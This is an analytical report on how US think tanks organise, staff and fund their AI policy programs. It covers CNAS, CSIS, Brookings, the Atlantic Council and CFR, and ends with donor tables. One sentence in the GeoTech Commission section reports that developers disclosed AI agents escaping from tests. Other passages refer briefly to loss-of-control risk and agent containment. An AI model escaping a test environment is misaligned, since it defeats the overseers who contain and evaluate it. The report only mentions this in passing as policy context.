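CSIS also began with separate projects. In 2018 one of its groups studied how the military could adopt and manage AI, with support from the American arm of the defense company Thales. The group's report was due that November, according to CSIS's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*. Two years later CSIS set up a task force on technology and intelligence under two former senior intelligence officials, Stephanie O'Sullivan and Avril Haines (CSIS 2020). The task force was to draw up a plan for using new technology to produce intelligence for American policymakers.

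CSIS gained a continuing AI program when it hired Allen from the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. On April 14, 2022, it named him director of a new AI Governance Project within its Strategic Technologies Program (CSIS, 2022). Allen, who had spent years trying to get the Defense Department to use more AI, said he wanted to lead a conversation about "accelerating the responsible and beneficial adoption" of the technology.

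The project became a center within a year. On April 3, 2023, CSIS opened the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies with a $5 million commitment from Romesh Wadhwani, a CSIS trustee (CSIS 2023). CSIS's *Launch Event* (2023) instead describes the money as a donation from the foundation he had set up in 2000. Wadhwani had made his career founding and running software and AI companies, in the industry that the center would study.

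Allen became the founding director, responsible for hiring a staff. He kept his fellowship in the Strategic Technologies Program, according to USCC's *Gregory C. Allen* (2023), a biography from a US commission on relations with China. In June, John Costello, who had helped create the White House office for cyber policy, became the center's deputy director. CSIS (2023) expected him to coordinate the center's research and events.

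The center's subjects under Allen followed from his background. CSIS promised research on how fast-changing technology affects national security, and the center's staff wrote about chip export controls, military use of AI and how other governments regulate it. CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* lists reports on Japan's approach to AI rules and on Russian drones, as well as private briefings and testimony to Congress. Much of the center's work was on defense and China, but its scope was wider than defense.

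It also had a podcast, *The AI Policy Podcast*, which Allen began in 2024. He had put out 92 episodes by the time he handed it over, according to Play Podcasts. CSIS advertised an episode every two weeks, but in 2025 there were 43, almost one a week. In February and March 2026, Allen covered Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and its court case, and interviewed people from Google DeepMind, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the *International AI Safety Report*. Think-tank reports take months to write, so a podcast lets the center comment on a dispute while officials are still arguing about it. But an hour of talk has less depth than a report because it doesn't go through the same editing or outside review.

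### A new director at CSIS

Aalok Mehta, who had worked on policy at Google and, earlier, at OpenAI, took over the center in the fall of 2025. CSIS (2025) announced the appointment on November 4. Allen remained as a senior adviser and host of the podcast until April 16, 2026, when he announced in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast* that he was leaving the institute. Mehta replaced him as host.

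The center now belongs to the Economic Security and Technology Department, and CSIS gave Mehta an agenda that fits the department: competing in everything from data centers to applications, managing the effects of AI on workers and the economy, and governing AI responsibly during global competition. The 2023 announcement barely mentioned jobs and retraining. Neither announcement mentioned misalignment or loss of control, though "governing AI responsibly" is vague enough to include them.

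Mehta's choice of topics fits the agenda fairly well. CSIS released a podcast episode in June on the shortage of technical talent in government, and fall episodes on start-ups and regulation and on public opposition to data centers (CSIS 2026). But CSIS's *Aalok Mehta* also lists a September report on global AI governance, written with Christopher Collins before a US-China summit, and October episodes on Russian drones and on AI cyber incidents. Under its new director, the program added economic subjects and kept the older ones.

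Some of CSIS's work on AI and war takes place outside the Wadhwani Center, at the Futures Lab, which is part of the Defense and Security Department. The lab's director, Benjamin Jensen, also teaches at the Marine Corps University and joined CSIS in September 2021 to work on future war and gaming (CSIS 2021). The Wadhwani Center's staff mostly study AI as a policy problem, while Jensen's team also uses it as a research tool, building AI applications into war games on subjects from major war to energy politics (CSIS, *Benjamin Jensen*).

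The lab's researchers combine those games with data analysis and controlled experiments, according to CSIS's *Futures Lab*. They also use red teaming, in which one group looks for weaknesses in another group's plan. CSIS lists the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, Lockheed Martin, Meta and Scale AI among the lab's own sponsors.

### What the two structures mean for the work

At CNAS, an economist can write about AI without leaving the economics program. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* came from one program and *Behind the Front Line*, on AI agents in the Defense Department, came from another. This arrangement makes sense because AI touches most of what a security institute studies, but it leaves subjects that don't clearly fit an older program dependent on a few people. Trade specialists will write about chips whether or not there is an AI project, but loss of control has no comparable group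 of specialists. At CNAS, much of that work has come from Hayum and Caleb Withers, who both helped write the 2026 reply to CAISI.

A named center helps outsiders know whom to call. It also puts one director in charge of deciding which AI policy issues to prioritize, so that person's interests matter a great deal. If a future director of the Wadhwani Center cared mainly about loss of control, that could become a major subject at CSIS fairly quickly, and the next director could drop it. The center does not cover everything, so a congressional aide who wanted to know what CSIS thinks about AI in war would have to read work from both the center and the Futures Lab.

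Money does not explain the difference very well. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects* lists a three-year grant to CNAS of about $5.1 million for AI governance, almost the same amount as the Wadhwani gift. The size of each institute may matter more. A separate AI center at CNAS would have taken a large share of its experts on chips, China or weapons. CSIS, with several times the staff, could build one without emptying its other departments.

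The Wadhwani Center has kept operating without its founder. CNAS has not had to run its AI work without Scharre, now its executive vice president, who has been involved since the first initiative in 2017.

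## How do Brookings, the Atlantic Council and the Council on Foreign Relations organize work on AI?

Brookings, the Atlantic Council and the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) cover more subjects than CNAS does, and AI is now relevant to most of them, including African economies and Russian propaganda. Brookings set up an initiative to connect its research centers. The Atlantic Council put five technology programs under one vice president, while CFR has mostly added individual fellows.

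### Brookings connects its centers

Brookings started its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative in 2018 to work across the institution. Elham Tabassi, its director since March 2025, came from NIST, where she was the lead author of the AI Risk Management Framework, a widely used guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. According to Brookings (2025), she also served on the federal task force that planned the National AI Research Resource. She coordinates AI work at Brookings from the Global Economy and Development program, which is separate from the department that studies war and diplomacy.

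Brookings' *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology* lists seven centers that do much of the research. The Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology and the John L. Thornton China Center belong to Foreign Policy. The Center for Technology Innovation is part of Governance Studies, and the Center for Regulation and Markets covers economics. The other three work on education, sustainable development and growth in Africa. Tabassi's initiative does its own research, but a large part of its job is to get these centers to share what they know.

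Her background fits the initiative's agenda. Brookings points to a lack of standard methods for testing and monitoring AI systems, and concludes that "we cannot govern what we cannot measure." Measurement matters for a program that screens job applicants as well as for a frontier model, so it is a sensible subject for seven very different centers to share. Brookings also plans an "AI capability hub" with its own data scientists, so that scholars can practice using the technology they write about.

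### One morning on jobs, power and war

On March 11, 2026, the initiative held an event with Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. The transcript, Brookings' *AI, Workers, and National Security in a Changing World* (2026), shows how Tabassi tried to combine several subjects in one program.

She began with work. Kelly mentioned estimates that AI could leave 12 million people unemployed by 2030 or soon after, but he thought anyone who claimed to know was probably lying. They then discussed electricity. The two utilities in greater Phoenix each supply about eight gigawatts, and companies that want to move there over the next five years would need another eight from each. Kelly proposed that AI companies and businesses that benefit from AI pay into a fund for the new power lines and plants, to keep the cost off household bills.

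Tabassi then asked about the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, which had objected to the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. She thought a company's internal safety policy had been serving as a rule of engagement for the military, and she asked whether laws written for human decision-makers were still adequate. Kelly wanted Congress to deal with this in the next defense authorization act. He favored keeping a human in the loop where possible, but he remembered exceptions from the 1991 Gulf War, when US aircraft fired missiles before Iraqi crews had switched on their radars and the missiles then found the radars on their own.

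Scott Anderson of Governance Studies moderated the panel that followed. He connected these subjects by saying that national security depends on better AI, which depends on chips and a bigger grid. Those depend on help from Congress, which in turn depends on voters not seeing AI as a threat to their lives. This is probably the best argument for a broad program. He then narrowed the discussion to national security because of the war in Iran and the Anthropic dispute.

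Only one of the three panelists, Thomas Wright of the Talbott Center, worked at Brookings. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, described what she calls the "double black box." Secrecy already hides much of the government's national security work, and the government is now adding algorithms whose reasoning even their users may not understand. A congressional committee must therefore get past both the secrecy and the opaque algorithms to judge whether an operation was lawful. Zachary Burdette of RAND discussed the risk of losing control of AI. His colleagues had simulated 24 kinds of AI crisis, and he thought that when an AI agent behaves dangerously, the company that built it may be among the best placed to help.

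Near the end, a World Bank employee in the audience suggested that the main issue in competition with China was how AI changes the economy. Wright agreed, but called it "a separate topic." Burdette recommended a RAND report on it, and the panel had no Brookings economist to discuss it further. The event covered jobs, power and war in one morning, but mostly one at a time.

### The Atlantic Council's five programs

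The Atlantic Council grouped its technology work in May 2024 under Graham Brookie, the founding director of one of the programs. Atlantic Council (2024) described four existing programs and a new one for training:

- The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which dates from 2016, uses public sources to expose hostile manipulation of information online.
- The GeoTech Center studies AI, data, space and climate, and brings technologists together with policymakers.
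- The Cyber Statecraft Initiative works on the security of computer systems and on conflict in cyberspace.
- The Democracy + Tech Initiative examines how the people who fund, build and govern technology affect rights and open societies.
- The Capacity Building Initiative trains officials and students. Its AI Connect course had about 300 policymakers from more than 70 countries in its first two rounds.

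None of them is an AI program by name, though the GeoTech Center comes closest. Brookie's job includes coordinating with other parts of the institution, for example with the Scowcroft Center on defense technology and with the Europe Center on transatlantic cooperation.

The Atlantic Council still had the same five programs in November 2026. On one day that month, it published Trisha Ray's warning that AI agents could weaken human judgment and Jay Morgan's proposal for an AI safety dialogue between Congress and the European Parliament. Earlier that year, it had published a report on NATO in which Dominika Kunertova warned that accidents and unintended escalation become more likely as militaries add AI components. Owen Daniels, a fellow in its defense program, meanwhile discussed the Anthropic dispute on television. Most of this work came from outside the GeoTech Center.

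### Two GeoTech Commissions

The GeoTech Center opened in 2020 and soon housed a Commission on the Geopolitical Impacts of New Technologies and Data, which reported in May 2021 after 14 months. John Goodman of Accenture Federal Services and Teresa Carlson of the software company Splunk co-chaired the commission. According to Atlantic Council (2021), the members included the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security. Four members of Congress, two from each party, were honorary co-chairs.

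AI was one of about 20 technologies the commission considered, along with genomics, satellites and quantum computing. Its main recommendations, in the Atlantic Council's *Report of the Commission on the Geopolitical Impacts of New Technologies*, were:

- a national strategy for technology and economic security
- a technology alliance of like-minded countries
- an American data privacy standard, and an organization with the power to audit trust in the digital economy
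- regular checks on supply chains, both physical and digital
- a global early-warning system for pandemics
- stronger security for commercial satellites
- training for workers whose jobs technology changes.

The NSCAI's final report, published two months earlier, was far more detailed on AI, but the GeoTech Commission's report had more on privacy and public health.

*The GeoTech Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Atlantic Council, describes a second commission, which worked from October 2025 to June 2026 and covered only AI. Besides the two co-chairs, it had 19 members, 13 of them from technology companies, including Nvidia, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. Goodman was a member again, this time for the Atlantic Council. No member came from a labor union, although jobs were among the commission's subjects. The Atlantic Council's own experts and contributors wrote the chapters.

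The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) presents seven general findings from its commissioners. They wanted public trust in AI, equal attention to inventing and using it, and urgent work on cybersecurity. They also wanted the government to manage AI as one connected system, build up allies, plan for the long term and measure results.

The commissioners argued that trust matters because Americans who associate AI with lost jobs and higher electricity bills will not support a national effort to lead in it. They cited a Stanford report in which 38 percent of Americans were excited about AI products, compared with roughly 80 percent of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand. They also thought the United States was too focused on the next model. Only 13 percent of American manufacturers had adopted AI, while the Chinese government wanted AI in 70 percent of its economy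 by 2027.

The commission's more specific advice covered six areas:

| Area | Problem | A main recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Federal AI research funding has stopped growing | Keep the NSCAI's spending target |
| Talent | The government has no regular measure of how AI affects jobs | Publish a quarterly Labor Department assessment |
| Governance | Agencies and states follow a patchwork of rules | Create a federal framework, including incident reporting |
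| Supply chain | Cuts have weakened federal cybersecurity bodies | Restore them before adding new AI security bodies |
| Energy | The electricity grid is aging | Speed up permits, and make data centers pay for infrastructure built only for them |
| Allies | Partners fear that Washington could switch off AI they rely on | Build AI systems from allied as well as American technology |

The commissioners also proposed a national scorecard to track all six areas. It would separate early warnings, such as longer waits to connect a data center to the grid, from later results, such as higher productivity. The distinction is useful because a government that watches only productivity will learn about a power shortage too late. But the commissioners described their recommendations as "directional rather than prescriptive," and many are too general for an official to carry out.

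The report covers severe risk only briefly. Tess deBlanc-Knowles and Ryan Pan, who wrote the innovation chapter, gave frontier models and AGI one short passage, mostly about organizations already working on the problem. They mentioned that CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, and they recommended international safety standards and more money for testing methods, partly because a serious failure could set the industry back by years. That is a reasonable argument to make to companies, but the harm to other people is a better reason. The governance chapter lists incident reporting as a subject for federal standards but doesn't define an incident or specify who must report one. Less than two months after the report came out, developers began disclosing that their agents had escaped from tests.

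Two of the chapters also differ in emphasis on chips. Sara Ann Brackett, in the supply-chain chapter, wanted export controls that constrain adversaries without undermining American companies' business or alienating allies. Joseph Webster and Frank Willey, in the energy chapter, worried that selling advanced chips to adversaries could raise prices for American data centers, leaving them less money for new power supplies. Their argument supports keeping strict controls while Brackett's supports caution about them, though an official could accept both.

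The Atlantic Council's earlier *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* took a much firmer view. It responded to President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. In the commission's report, Brackett noted only that the approval had "sparked substantial debate."

### The Council on Foreign Relations adds fellows

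CFR's think tank, the David Rockefeller Studies Program, appoints fellows by subject. Its technology work long centered on a program in digital and cyberspace policy under Adam Segal, who also writes about competition with China. Recently appointed fellows cover AI as part of several other subjects.

In May 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations hired Jessica Brandt to study AI, national security and the governance of new technology. Jim Baker joined in October as senior fellow for strategic competition, a role that covers how new technologies change defense innovation (Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Welcomes Jim Baker as Senior Fellow for Strategic Competition* (2025)). Michael Horowitz, who had been a fellow in 2021 and 2022, returned to the council to work on technology and innovation, including in defense.

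Chris McGuire joined the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in November 2025 as part of its China Strategy Initiative. According to *CFR Welcomes Chris McGuire as Senior Fellow for China and Emerging Technologies*, his work focuses on keeping the American lead in AI and chips, including through export controls. He previously helped design such controls at the National Security Council and, before that, directed research and analysis at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. CFR's visiting fellows for 2026–27 also include a technologist in residence.

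CFR can spread its fellows' ideas through its members, an advantage that Brookings and the Atlantic Council cannot easily copy. It has more than 5,000 members, many of them prominent in foreign policy, according to its job advertisement *Research Fellow, Artificial Intelligence*. They include critics of the AI industry as well as people from business and government. Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group, announced that its AI governance counsel, J.B. Branch, had been chosen for CFR's term-member program.

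CFR's magazine, *Foreign Affairs*, also has many readers among officials and diplomats. Its editor, Daniel Kurtz-Phelan, interviewed CFR fellow Sebastian Mallaby about AI competition. Mallaby called complete national independence in AI, from chips to models, "kind of a crazy objective," according to CFR's transcript. Interviews like this may reach people who would never look for a think-tank paper on the subject.

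### Two fellows, two policies on China

Mallaby, a financial journalist, is a senior fellow for international economics. After visiting China in 2026, he argued in the *New York Times* that American controls on AI chips had failed (The Wire China, 2026). He wanted the United States and China to reach an agreement on AI safety, which he compared to American and Soviet agreements on nuclear weapons (The Wire China, 2026).

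McGuire gave nearly the opposite advice before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he wrote that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommended narrow talks combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls, and thought nothing else would change Beijing's position.

Mallaby and McGuire both want AI to be safe and would talk to China, but they disagree about whether the chip controls help. The controls give American negotiators little to bargain with if they barely slow China down, but if they do slow it down, relaxing them early would give away an advantage. McGuire's defense of the policy calls for some caution because he helped write it. But he was also the State Department's lead expert on nuclear arms control with Russia, so he knows the history behind Mallaby's comparison well.

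Mallaby and McGuire have discussed the question on *The Spillover*, Mallaby's podcast at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). The episode's title, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, is much closer to Mallaby's view than to McGuire's. CFR published both men's arguments without choosing between them.

### What breadth brings, and what it costs

Think tanks that cover many subjects are more likely to notice effects of AI that a defense specialist might leave out. The second GeoTech Commission asked for regular figures on jobs and warned in its governance chapter that a badly designed federal law could override state protections for civil rights and public safety. At a Brookings event on military AI, the audience also heard about electricity bills in Phoenix. By comparison, the AI center at CSIS made jobs prominent on its agenda only when it changed directors in 2025.

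Under this arrangement, as at CNAS, a subject outside the older departments can end up with too few people working on it. At the Brookings event, the panelist who raised loss of control came from RAND, which has a center on the geopolitics of AGI. Tabassi's knowledge of testing would be useful on that subject, but she also has to coordinate work on schools, markets and African growth. A specialized program can assign a few people to one problem for a year, though it may still choose a different problem, as the early work at CNAS and CSIS showed.

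Disagreement among a think tank's scholars is less of a problem than it may seem, because a reader who follows their arguments can learn which facts would settle them. Wright told the Brookings audience that the export controls had been "relatively effective" and that the chances of global governance of AI were very small, even though Brookings has held unofficial talks on AI with Tsinghua University in Beijing. Brookings scholars disagreed again at a roundtable in September. However, a congressional aide may cite only the fellow they agree with and attribute that view to the whole institution.

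A commission may agree on common advice by choosing words that everyone can accept. Brackett's chapter calls for "calibrated" export controls, which both Mallaby and McGuire could probably support. It is also hard to tell whose advice a commission's report represents. The Atlantic Council stated in 2021 that the authors alone were responsible for the first commission's report and that the Council did not necessarily endorse it. The second commission's report includes a request not to attribute its findings to any individual commissioner or institution, although the Atlantic Council's president was one of the commissioners.

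## Where do the programs' experts come from, and where do they go next?

Many of the people who lead AI work at these think tanks used to work for a government, and some have moved back and forth more than once, a pattern Americans call the revolving door. Fewer have come from AI companies or left to join them.

### Six people who came from government

Paul Scharre's main subject at CNAS grew out of his Pentagon job. There he led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, according to CNAS's *Paul Scharre*. When the department later revised the directive, CNAS published his analysis of the new version. Few people could have known the text as well, but he was assessing changes to a policy he had helped write.

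Gregory Allen worked on competitive strategy at the rocket company Blue Origin before joining the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to MWC Barcelona's *Speaker Bio*. As the center's director of strategy and policy, he oversaw the Pentagon's AI strategy and met foreign officials and officers, including some from China. CSIS (2022) welcomed his experience in business and government when it hired him.

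Colin Kahl has served under two Democratic presidents and spent much of the time between those posts at universities and think tanks, including CNAS and the Council on Foreign Relations. As undersecretary of defense for policy from 2021 to 2023, he oversaw a National Defense Strategy that called China the "pacing challenge", the rival against which the Pentagon measures its plans. He now directs an institute at Stanford and is a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings, where he studies how AI and other new technologies could help deter China. His Brookings profile also lists advisory roles at RAND and Macro Advisory Partners, a consulting firm.

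Unlike the others, Elham Tabassi spent much of her time in government on technical work. In more than 25 years as a civil servant, she led research and evaluations on machine learning and computer vision, according to Brookings' *Elham Tabassi*. She was also chief technology officer of the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI, FedScoop reported. When Brookings hired her, it noted that she had served in administrations of both parties.

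According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Emily Kilcrease* (2024), Emily Kilcrease was the senior career staffer at the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. She also coordinated the office's work on export controls. In May 2026, she testified about China at her former office's hearing on industrial overcapacity. In *Oral Statement of Emily Kilcrease*, Kilcrease (2026) told the panel that she was drawing on her research at CNAS and her time in government.

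Janet Egan came to CNAS from the Australian prime minister's department. She had worked on 5G security, foreign investment and infrastructure rules, and was the first director of policy in Australia's Office of Supply Chain Resilience, according to CNAS's *Janet Egan*. At CNAS she studied how governments can use compute to govern advanced AI. She was still advising Australia in August 2026, when she gave the interview that became CNAS's *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia* (2026). One of its subjects was whether hosting data centers could give the country some influence over AI safety.

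### Into government, or on to a company

Seth Center led the writing of the NSCAI's final report and then became a senior adviser at SCSP. According to Sunnylands' *Dr. Seth Center*, he went from there to the State Department as acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Daniel Remler led AI policy in the envoy's office before he joined CNAS.

Chris Meserole, a former director of the AI initiative at Brookings, now runs the Frontier Model Forum. NIST's *Speaker Bios* describes the forum as an "industry-supported non-profit" that works on the safety of frontier models. At Brookings, Meserole helped start unofficial talks on military AI with Chinese experts. He was still taking part after he left, according to the transcript of Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

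Dean Ball also stayed on as a nonresident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank, when he joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures in 2026, according to FAI's *Updates from the AI Team*. Michael Sellitto likewise holds an adjunct post at CNAS while working at Anthropic. These titles give a think tank's researchers a contact inside a company. But they also let a company's head of strategy or global affairs appear in public as a think-tank fellow, so readers need to see both jobs listed.

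Aalok Mehta, who directs the AI center at CSIS, has worked in government, industry and think tanks. He held posts at the White House, the Federal Communications Commission and the House of Representatives, and ran domestic policy at OpenAI when it released ChatGPT. CSIS introduced him as a technologist, among other things, but his company jobs were in policy and his doctoral work was on US-China competition in AI, so experience at an AI company does not necessarily include building AI.

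### A partial count at CNAS

In mid-November 2026 the AI Policy Lab at CNAS had 12 resident researchers, counting one visiting fellow but not adjuncts or an administrator. The count below covers five of them: Scharre, Kilcrease, Remler, Vivek Chilukuri and Ben Hayum. It relies on official biographies, including CNAS's *Vivek Chilukuri*, *Daniel Remler* and *Ben Hayum*. A government post means a job in the armed forces, the executive branch or a congressional office. Technical training means a degree in science, engineering or computing.

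- **Government:** four of the five had held a government post. Hayum is the exception.
- **Technical training:** at least two have it. Scharre has a bachelor's degree in physics, and Hayum has a master's in computer science.
- **AI companies:** none of the five came to CNAS from one.

Depending on the other seven, from four to eleven of the 12 experts could have government experience. Three of the five also run a program or help run the whole institute, and senior people have had more time for a government career.

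Hayum has the most training in machine learning of the five but is also the most junior. He was a doctoral student working on AI security and interpretability, the study of how models work internally, before he became a research assistant at CNAS. James Sanders, who came from Epoch AI, also joined in a junior post, as a research associate.

Junior and mid-level staff often leave quickly. Egan and Michael Depp were both on the CNAS team for AI security and stability at the start of 2026. By November, Egan was an adjunct and the lab did not list Depp. Egan, Spencer Michaels and Caleb Withers wrote *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report on managing AI risks. A year later, CNAS's *Technology & National Security* listed Withers as a staff researcher, Egan as an adjunct and Michaels as an independent researcher. With so few specialists, losing one can interrupt a line of work.

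### What former officials bring

A former official's most useful knowledge is probably procedural. A proposal to restrict chip sales has to specify which agency will act, under which law, and how companies can apply for a license. Somebody like Kilcrease has seen agencies argue over such details and can tell which version is likely to survive. An outsider with a better idea may propose something no office has the power to do.

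Contacts are part of the job description. When CSIS advertised for a director of its AI center in 2025, it wanted someone who would deal regularly with the administration, congressional offices, foreign officials and senior company leaders, and use a wider network to raise money. CNAS's job advertisement *Fellow / Senior Fellow, Technology and National Security Program* lists consulting senior defense officials and members of Congress among the duties. People who used to work with these officials have an advantage, though their contacts become less useful when the other party wins the White House.

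Think tanks clearly value credibility, though it is harder to measure. CNAS (2023) introduced Chilukuri, a former Senate and State Department aide, as an expert trusted in both places. Richard Fontaine, its chief executive, said this background would help CNAS develop bipartisan policies. CNAS (2021) had made a similar case for Kilcrease. Fontaine said her years of work on trade and investment made her "uniquely suited" to her job.

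A security clearance is harder to take to a new job, because it lets a former official see secret material only while the government has a reason to show it. A seat on an advisory board can provide that reason. Kahl sat on one, the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon's leaders, until April 2025. People with clearances can't publish the secrets they learn, but they may know which public claims to avoid repeating.

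### What may be missing

Machine-learning knowledge is the most obvious gap. A former trade official can judge whether a licensing rule is workable, but may have to ask a colleague whether a safety test measures what its designers think it measures. This gap matters more now that officials have to decide whether a company can contain its own agents than it did when the main questions were about budgets and procurement. CNAS seems aware of the need. When it hired Remler, Sanders and Liam Epstein together, Chilukuri praised the mix of government experience, quantitative analysis and subject knowledge. However, only Remler, the former official, has stayed on the resident staff.

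The five CNAS experts have less experience in civil society than in government. Chilukuri once worked for the National Democratic Institute, which supports democracy abroad, and Hayum was an intern at Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI advocacy group. But none of the five came to CNAS from a labor union or a civil-rights group. People who have represented workers or victims of surveillance would probably choose different research questions.

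Former officials may also find it hard to judge their own decisions. The clearest case is Chris McGuire, who helped write chip export controls and now defends them at the Council on Foreign Relations. Nikita Lalwani is another. She covered chips, AI and export controls at the National Security Council and is now a nonresident scholar at Carnegie. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Nikita Lalwani*, she also advises a law firm's clients on national security and critical technologies. Her experience is relevant to Carnegie's work, but readers would want to know about her old job and current clients when she writes about these subjects.

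Think tanks usually answer such concerns by saying that their experts are independent. At the 2025 event on talks with China, Kahl reminded the audience that speakers' views were their own and that Brookings was committed to independence. That is a fair answer to the charge that somebody dictates what fellows write, but it doesn't address how think tanks choose them, because independent people with similar careers can still overlook the same thing.

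### Fellowships, and who pays for them

One way to broaden the range of experts is to pay technically trained people to work in policy for a year or two. TechCongress, a non-profit that places technologists in Congress, lists Ben Edelman as a fellow. He has a doctorate in computer science from Harvard and leads work on agent security at CAISI, according to TechCongress' *Ben Edelman*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduces fellows working on subjects such as how the government evaluates frontier models before using them.

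The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical backgrounds in government and think tanks. In November 2025, Horizon, CNAS and FAI started the AI Policy Leadership Network, a part-time program for experienced people from government, the military, think tanks and industry. The program is meant to build ties among them, so they will probably gain more contacts than technical knowledge.

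Other arrangements put think-tank researchers inside agencies. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets the US government borrow specialists from universities and non-profits, which usually keep paying their salaries. Emily Weinstein of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) went to the Commerce Department under this law, according to CSET's *Emily Weinstein*. She advised the office that runs export controls.

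The best-documented dispute concerns another CSET researcher, Ben Buchanan. Jason Matheny, the center's founding director, took senior posts in the Biden White House in March 2021 and used the personnel act to bring Buchanan in to work on AI policy. The Washington Examiner obtained documents about the arrangement through a public-records request, and its *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan and the federal government reimbursed it every month. Almost all of CSET's funding then came from Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round.

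Buchanan helped design the restrictions on chip exports to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, complained to federal agencies in 2024 that AI fellows might be shaping policy for their organizations' funders. He accused large AI companies of influencing the Biden administration "from the inside".

Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Congress had passed the law to bring in technical academics and that President Trump had used it too. The Washington Examiner conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them.

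The reimbursements weaken the strongest version of Cruz's charge, because taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, ultimately covered Buchanan's White House salary. Anthropic's letter came after he had left the government, so it is evidence that he and the company agreed, not that the company directed him. But Buchanan's defense doesn't answer the narrower worry that a foundation that spends $97 million on one research center in three years can strongly influence who looks qualified when the White House needs an AI adviser. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can no longer profit from it personally, but his foundation can still decide which experts to support.

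Ryan Fedasiuk was once an adviser on Chinese technology at the State Department, on a fellowship that CSET sponsored, and an adjunct fellow at CNAS. CNAS's *Ryan Fedasiuk* discloses the sponsor, which helps, but a reader would still have to look up who was funding CSET.

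## Who pays for the programs, and does the money shape the advice?

American law does not require think tanks to name their donors. CNAS, CSIS, Brookings and the Atlantic Council name theirs anyway, though they mostly give the amounts as ranges. Their lists for 2025 include AI developers, chipmakers, arms makers, governments that buy AI, and a foundation concerned about AI's risks. So most of the wealthy groups with a stake in AI policy help pay for advice about it.

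### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, started with small grants to CNAS. In October 2020 it gave $24,350 to plan work on AI governance, and it lists a further $116,744 that month for projects on AI and security. In September 2021 it gave $101,187 for American, Russian, Chinese and European experts to discuss how to keep military AI from causing a war by miscalculation, according to its *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI*. The three-year grant of about $5.1 million, made in July 2022, was about 50 times the size of the September 2021 grant. Open Philanthropy filed all four grants under potential risks from advanced AI.

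Founders Pledge, a charity whose members are mostly entrepreneurs, gives less. It made two grants to CNAS in 2023 and 2024, totaling $256,774, according to Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, which draws on tax filings. It also paid for CNAS's 2025 report *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*.

An individual donor can matter more than foundations when that person pays for a whole program, as Romesh Wadhwani did at CSIS and Eric Schmidt did at SCSP.

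The table below compares some of the companies and Coefficient Giving. The CNAS and CSIS entries cover the year to September 2025 and come from CNAS's donor page and CSIS's *Corporations* and *Foundation and Nonprofit*. The Atlantic Council entries cover calendar year 2025 and come from its *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026).

| Donor (thousands of dollars) | CNAS | CSIS | Atlantic Council |
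|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 500+ | 5–49 | 1,000+ |
| Amazon | 500+ | 250+ | 100–249 |
| Amazon Web Services, listed separately | 100–249 | – | 500–999 |
| Google | 100–249 | 100–249 | 250–499 |
| Meta | 100–249 | 50–99 | 100–249 |
| Microsoft | 50–99 | 100–249 | 100–249 |
| Nvidia | 50–99 | 50–99 | 50–99 |
| Qualcomm | 100–249 | 250+ | 100–249 |
| Northrop Grumman | 500+ | 250+ | 250–499 |
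| Lockheed Martin | 100–249 | 250+ | 100–249 |

Amazon is also a large donor to Brookings. Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026) lists it as giving between $500,000 and $999,999 in the year to June 2025. Brookings' *BI FY25 2nd half Contributor Update* (2026) puts it in the same band for the following six months, now alongside Google's charitable arm.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears on the lists in the table, although Anthropic employees sit on a CNAS forum and sat on an Atlantic Council commission. Some of the donors are investors in the two companies, including Amazon and Google in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI.

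Governments pay too. The Pentagon's AI office is in the top donor band at CNAS, and the Defense and State Departments each gave the Atlantic Council at least $1 million in 2025. NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, gave the Atlantic Council between $50,000 and $99,999. CSIS's *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* lists Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in the top donor band. All three have large chip industries and an interest in American defense policy. The embassy of the United Arab Emirates gave the Atlantic Council at least $1 million, and its government wants American chips for a very large data-center project with OpenAI.

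### CNAS's donors, added up

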